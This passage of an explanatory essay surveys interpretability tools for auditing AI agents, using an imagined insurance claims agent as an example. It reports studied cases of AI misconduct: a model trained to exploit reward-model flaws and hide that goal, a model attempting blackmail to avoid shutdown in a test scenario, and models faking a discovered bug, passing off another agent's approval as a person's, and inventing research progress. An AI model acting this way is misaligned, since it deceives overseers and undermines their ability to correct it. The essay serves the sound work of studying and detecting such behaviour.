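The lens is also largely uninterpretable in the first third of the model's layers, and its basic form can show only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### What these tools have added to audits

The fairest test of an auditing tool is a model with a planted problem. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also discouraged the model from mentioning its goal.

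The researchers found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew about the goal and had trained their transcoder on documents describing the flaws. The result shows that the method can find such a goal, but not how often an auditor without this knowledge would succeed.

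Anthropic has also used the Jacobian lens on commercial models. In one invented scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat" before the model wrote anything, but also "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

The researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake" and similar words and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. If the runs had been independent, the $3/n$ rule would have put the upper bound on the original failure rate at about 1.7%, well below the 7% seen after suppression. The clean record was therefore misleading about how the model might behave when it didn't recognise a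 test.

The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use. The scenario was extreme, the 180 runs used only six prompts, and the researchers used the lens's results on those same prompts to choose which words to suppress. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the lens to examine several cases of misconduct. In one, the model failed to find a fault in some software, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its approach and "fake" as it began to add the fault. In another case, the model had a second agent approve an action, then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message.

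In these cases, auditors could see the misconduct in the record of the model's actions, and the lens helped them judge whether it was an honest mistake. This could matter to an insurer whose claims agent reported that a claims handler had approved a payment when another agent had. The agent would need a different fix if it was confused about who had approved the payment than if it was being deceptive.

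The lens also helped explain an odd response that Anthropic described in the system card for Opus 4.5. An auditing agent gave the model false search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and reported invented research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the false results, which suggests that the model treated them as an attempt to manipulate it. Someone who read only the answer might have concluded that the model was hiding bad news about its developer.

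### Google DeepMind's doubts about features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become more sceptical about sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, it reported that the autoencoders performed poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, did better than classifiers based on the autoencoders' features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, it moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems where it could measure progress, and it chose to start with the simplest method that might work.

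This is strong evidence against using features when a simpler tool will do. If the insurer already suspects that postcodes matter, it could train a probe to detect their influence, or rerun old claims with different postcodes. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools can test a hypothesis once someone has thought of it, but they argue that features are still useful because thinking of it is often the hardest part. Few people would have guessed, for instance, that a model adds two numbers by combining an estimate with a table of last digits.

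Anthropic's researchers don't regard their current features as final either, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Lindsey and colleagues expect better methods to replace their transcoders. The Jacobian lens doesn't need a trained dictionary, and the evidence for it comes largely from tests of whether changing a pattern changes the model's behaviour. That seems close to the practical standard Google DeepMind now prefers.

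### From one token to a whole run

An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting experiments to check it. If a claims agent writes 5,000 tokens in a run, studying one graph per token for an hour each would take nearly three years of full-time work.

An investigator would not need to study them all and could concentrate on the token at which the agent chose to withhold payment. But if the mistake was a failed document search 20 steps earlier, a perfect explanation of that token would show only that the model responded sensibly to an empty search result. The investigator would first need the execution log to find the step that mattered. Longer texts also make the graphs larger, and an agent's context is far longer than a question about Dallas.

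The Jacobian lens is easier to apply to a long run because software can produce the lists automatically, but there are so many lists that they are hard to read. At 25 layers for each of 5,000 tokens, there would be 125,000. Anthropic has experimented with AI agents that use the lens in audits, but METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI readers can invent or overlook things even in ordinary text, and isolated words such as "fake" leave more room for error.

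All these methods require access to the model's activations. An insurer that rents its model would have to ask the developer to do the work, or use an open-weight model instead.

### The case for looking inside anyway

Some interpretability researchers nevertheless argue that only internal states can give a reliable and complete picture of what a model is doing. A model performs a large computation on its input before it writes the first token, and another for each token after that. No training method could make it put all of this into words. Training can make reasoning traces more faithful, but never perfectly so, and a developer who has to consider deliberate deception can't assume that a trace is faithful. These researchers don't necessarily think that today's interpretability tools are good enough.

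The argument that text alone can't provide a complete account is convincing, but it doesn't follow that readings of internal states are more reliable at present. A trace can omit the cause of a decision, and so can a graph with large error terms or a lens that covers a small part of the activations. For now, auditors can learn more by comparing these sources. If the missing invoice is the reason given in the trace, the lens shows suspicion of fraud, and rerunning the file with another postcode changes the decision, they have good reason to investigate.

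### Where the 2027 target stands

In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. With 2027 a few months away, Anthropic's published results show that its tools can detect some problems, including ones that a model's output doesn't reveal. The results don't establish what share of problems the tools catch. The Jacobian lens researchers state that they do not claim all misaligned reasoning passes through the part of the model they can read.

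Showing that Anthropic had met the target would require a different kind of evidence. Developers could plant a wide variety of problems in some models and give these models, mixed with unaltered ones, to auditors who don't know which are which. The auditors would have to find most of the problems with few false alarms, and do better with the internal tools than without them. Even then, the result would apply only to problems similar to those the developers had thought to plant.

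## How complete an explanation of a large model can be

However good these tools become, an auditor will have to decide when to stop explaining, because an account of the claims agent's decision could always include another feature, layer or influence from the training data. Where to stop depends on what someone wants to know. An explanation is adequate for a question to the extent that it correctly predicts what the system would do under the changes that matter to the person asking.

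Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this idea into their definition of faithfulness. They first choose a set of changes and a tolerance, $\xi$. If a change shifts the model's output by $\Delta$, and someone using only the explanation would predict a shift of $\hat{\Delta}$, they require

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for every change in the set.

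In the imagined reruns of the insurance claim, the agent withheld payment in 90 of 100 runs with the original file, 2 of 100 with an invoice added and 45 of 100 with a postcode from across the city. Suppose a prediction is acceptable if it is within 10 percentage points of the result. The explanation "no invoice, no payment" might predict that adding the invoice would cut the rate of withheld payments by 90 points and that changing the postcode would have no effect. The actual drops are 88 and 45 points, so only the first prediction is acceptable. The explanation is therefore good enough for a claimant who wants to know how to get paid, but not for one who suspects discrimination.

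The reruns answer her question, "Would another postcode have changed the result?", reasonably well. With 100 runs of each version, the postcode changes the refusal rate by 45 percentage points, give or take about 11. A different postcode would have roughly halved the chance of a refusal.

Madsen and colleagues add that the changes must be ones the model learned to handle in training. If the insurer deleted the postcode, the agent might withhold payment because the file is unlike those it was trained on. Replacing the postcode with another real one avoids this problem.

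"Why exactly this wording?" is much harder to answer. Suppose the insurer's letter is 200 tokens long and each token had a probability of 0.6 when the software drew it. The chance of getting the same letter again from the same file is $0.6^{200}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-45}$. Almost every rerun would produce a different letter even if the file had not changed, so comparing letters would be little help in working out why a particular phrase appeared. A full answer would have to cover all 200 tokens, and for many of them part of the answer would be chance. The insurer could still explain something less specific, such as why the letter mentioned missing documents.

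### What a short explanation leaves out

Any explanation that a person can read omits nearly all of the computation. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to process each token. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. For a run of 100,000 tokens, the total is

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^5 = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

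This count leaves out the work of comparing tokens, which adds more operations as the text gets longer. Someone reading one operation per second would need over 600 million years to read the whole run. A 300-word explanation has one word for every 70 trillion operations.

Good explanations discard detail, so these numbers don't settle how well a large model can be explained. An engineer can explain why a tyre burst by giving its pressure and temperature, although it contained more than $10^{23}$ molecules. Tracking each molecule would make the explanation worse. The missing detail doesn't matter because nearly every arrangement of the molecules at that pressure and temperature would also have burst the tyre.

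Omitting a detail misleads people when that detail would have changed a prediction they rely on. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example. It studies a small OpenAI model that writes Python code. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets instead of one. A natural summary of the findings is that the model counts how deeply the lists are nested, which correctly predicts what it does with ordinary lists.

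The model relies on an average rather than an exact count. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 100 tokens, its average falls to 0.02 and the model closes it with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the mechanism and then confirmed it in the full model. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

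"It counts" and "it averages" are equally short, so the problem with the first explanation isn't its length. Testing only short lists would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, a summary of how the claims agent handles ten-page files may be wrong about 200-page files.

### How hard it is to find the smallest explanation

One way to shorten an explanation without making it wrong is to look for the smallest part of the model that produces the decision. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined how difficult this search is. They define a circuit $C$ as a subset of a network's neurons. It is sufficient for an input $x$ if it gives the same output as the whole network $M$ when the other neurons are switched off:

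$$C(x) = M(x)$$

A network of only 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A cleverer method could skip many subsets, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. Unless most computer scientists are wrong about a famous open question, this means no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. The problem remains hard for networks with fewer layers, and even when the goal is only a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

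The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input instead of one. Adolfi and colleagues also considered the smallest set of facts in an input that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the input contains. A claimant might think of this set as the shortest true list of reasons. Finding it is hard even for a network with a single hidden layer.

These proofs concern the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Transformers contain such networks, so searching them neuron by neuron runs into the same difficulty. Trained models might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

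But an insurer rarely needs the smallest circuit, and some less ambitious searches are easy. For instance, an engineer could switch off neurons one at a time until the decision changes. The neurons that remained just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last one switched off is essential to it. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests. The circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, but it gives the engineer a place to intervene. Finding neurons that respond to a particular concept is also easy in this sense.

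The search is also easier when an auditor already suspects particular neurons. If she thinks that ten of them carry the influence of the postcode, she can switch off every combination of them in 1,024 tests. The hardness results are a more serious obstacle to someone who claims to have found the whole mechanism, or one that holds for every file the agent might receive. A circuit can match the model on every example in a test and fail on others. Researchers call this an "interpretability illusion", and Adolfi and colleagues argue that it arises partly because explaining all inputs is harder than explaining known ones.

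### When several explanations fit

Even if an engineer finds a mechanism that passes every test, other mechanisms may pass them too. The two imaginary claims agents, for instance, reach the same decision on every file in different ways.

Researchers can tell some such mechanisms apart by changing values inside the network. In a common test, they take a value the network computes for one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. But work published in 2025 showed that different algorithms can pass this test perfectly on the same network, and that a single algorithm can match several parts of the network equally well.

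Practical methods have a related problem with stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change which circuits researchers find for the same behaviour. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, produce different sets of features when trained on the same model from different random starting points. An auditor who reports a "suspicious claimant" feature should therefore check whether it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from a different starting point.

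Mechanistic explanations are not arbitrary, even though the question "What algorithm is the model running?" may not have a unique answer. If two explanations make the same predictions about every change of postcode, the claimant's question has an answer, and she has no reason to care which explanation is right. The choice matters more to an engineer who wants to repair the agent. If she removes the part of the network identified in one explanation, the agent may still treat the postcodes differently because another part can do the same job, so she has to test the repair as well as the explanation.

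### Why a score for each input can mislead

Many companies explain models with feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are "complete" in a narrow, technical sense. The scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output for this case, $f(x)$, and the average output for a set of comparison cases:

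$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Both methods are also "linear". If the inputs' effects simply add together, the score for each input depends only on that input's own effect.

Suppose an insurer uses simple software that looks only at the sum claimed. It withholds payment on 60% of claims for £2,000, compared with an average of 20% for the comparison cases. Because the sum is the only input, it must get the whole 40-point difference as its score. But the score would be the same whether the software withheld payment more or less often on claims for £1,900. A claimant who sees "sum claimed: +40" might wrongly expect a slightly smaller claim to have a better chance of being paid.

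*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for any method that is both complete and linear, the scores can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. The proof assumes that the input can vary over a continuous range, that some comparison cases lie outside the range in question, and that the model is flexible enough to take many different shapes. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and the scores do work for linear models.

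The theorem is about what the scores can guarantee when nothing else is known about the model, so they may still help in particular cases. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the scores failed on average, both in a mathematical family of models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Of the theoretical results, this one affects everyday practice most directly, because companies already use such scores to answer these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model many times with the relevant input changed. The insurer can test for the effect of a postcode this way.

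*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of inputs that tend to vary together, such as postcode and property value, cannot be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on the postcode and the other mainly on the property value. A faithful ranking would put the postcode first for one model and the property value first for the other, while a stable ranking would give the same order for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete. The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

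This could affect an American lender that has to give its principal reasons for refusing credit. If the lender retrains its model, the main reason for refusing the same applicant may change even though the new model is no more accurate, so the lender can't assume last year's analysis applies to this year's model. The lender still has to give true reasons, since the result doesn't rule out an accurate ranking for the one model that made the decision.

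### Models built to be understood

An organisation could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can understand from the start. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for using interpretable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argued that explanations of black boxes must be wrong in places, since an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data are well organised and each input has a clear meaning, as in a table of someone's debts and income.

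Her argument is persuasive for credit scores but harder to apply to a language model, which has to interpret letters, photographs and repair estimates before making a decision. Researchers have therefore tried to make language models themselves easier to understand.

Gao and colleagues trained transformers while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to follow. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they removed everything the model didn't need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

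One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. When Gao and colleagues disabled nearly everything outside such a circuit, the model could still do the task, but it did badly when they disabled only the circuit. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

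*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to use. If the insurer now pays 10p to process a claim, the same work could cost between £10 and £100. The researchers also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one to explain a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. Their early experiments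 with this approach covered only simple coding tasks.

### An 8-billion-weight model with named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, has tried a much cheaper approach on a larger model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion weights that, just before producing its output, has to express its internal state in terms of concepts. About 33,000 of these have names that come from labelled training text. The model discovers another 100,000 or so by itself, and a "residual" holds whatever is left. The score for each possible token $y$ is an exact sum:

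$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the residual. Suppose the score for "withhold" is 5.0, of which 3.0 comes from a concept named "missing documents", 1.2 from a discovered concept that has no name, and 0.8 from the residual. The two concepts supply 84% of the score, but the named one supplies only 60%. Guide Labs reports that named and discovered concepts together accounted for over 84% of the contributions on text the model had not seen.

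Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model at Guide Labs, report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computation, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale, and all four measures of interpretability improved. These are the company's own results, and models with 100 billion or more active weights are far larger than any it trained.

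An online forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum largely answers this objection, because changing a concept's contribution necessarily changes the score. The labels are a weaker point because a concept named "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. In the insurance case, "missing documents" might carry information about the postcode, and the claimant would then see correct numbers under a misleading label.

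The sum also describes only the last stage of the computation. An ordinary transformer computes everything before it, including how strongly to activate "missing documents" for a particular file. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They are also more careful than the original announcement about tracing outputs to training data. The method finds training text that the model represents similarly, which doesn't show that this text caused the output.

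### Keeping the decision outside the language model

The insurer could follow Rudin's advice for part of the work without waiting for a better language model. Its agent would read each file and record a few facts, such as whether there is an invoice, when the damage happened and whether the policy covers it. The insurer would then apply a short written rule that does not use the postcode to determine whether to pay. Anyone could trace the decision exactly from the recorded facts, and a claims handler could check those facts against the file.

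The postcode could still affect how the model reads an ambiguous photograph or a vague repair estimate, so the insurer would have to rerun files with different postcodes here too. But it would be testing answers to specific questions, many of which have a right answer that a person can check. This design is less flexible. If a claimant has no invoice because her plumber went out of business, the insurer will reject her claim under a rule that requires one, unless somebody anticipated that case or a person reviews the file.
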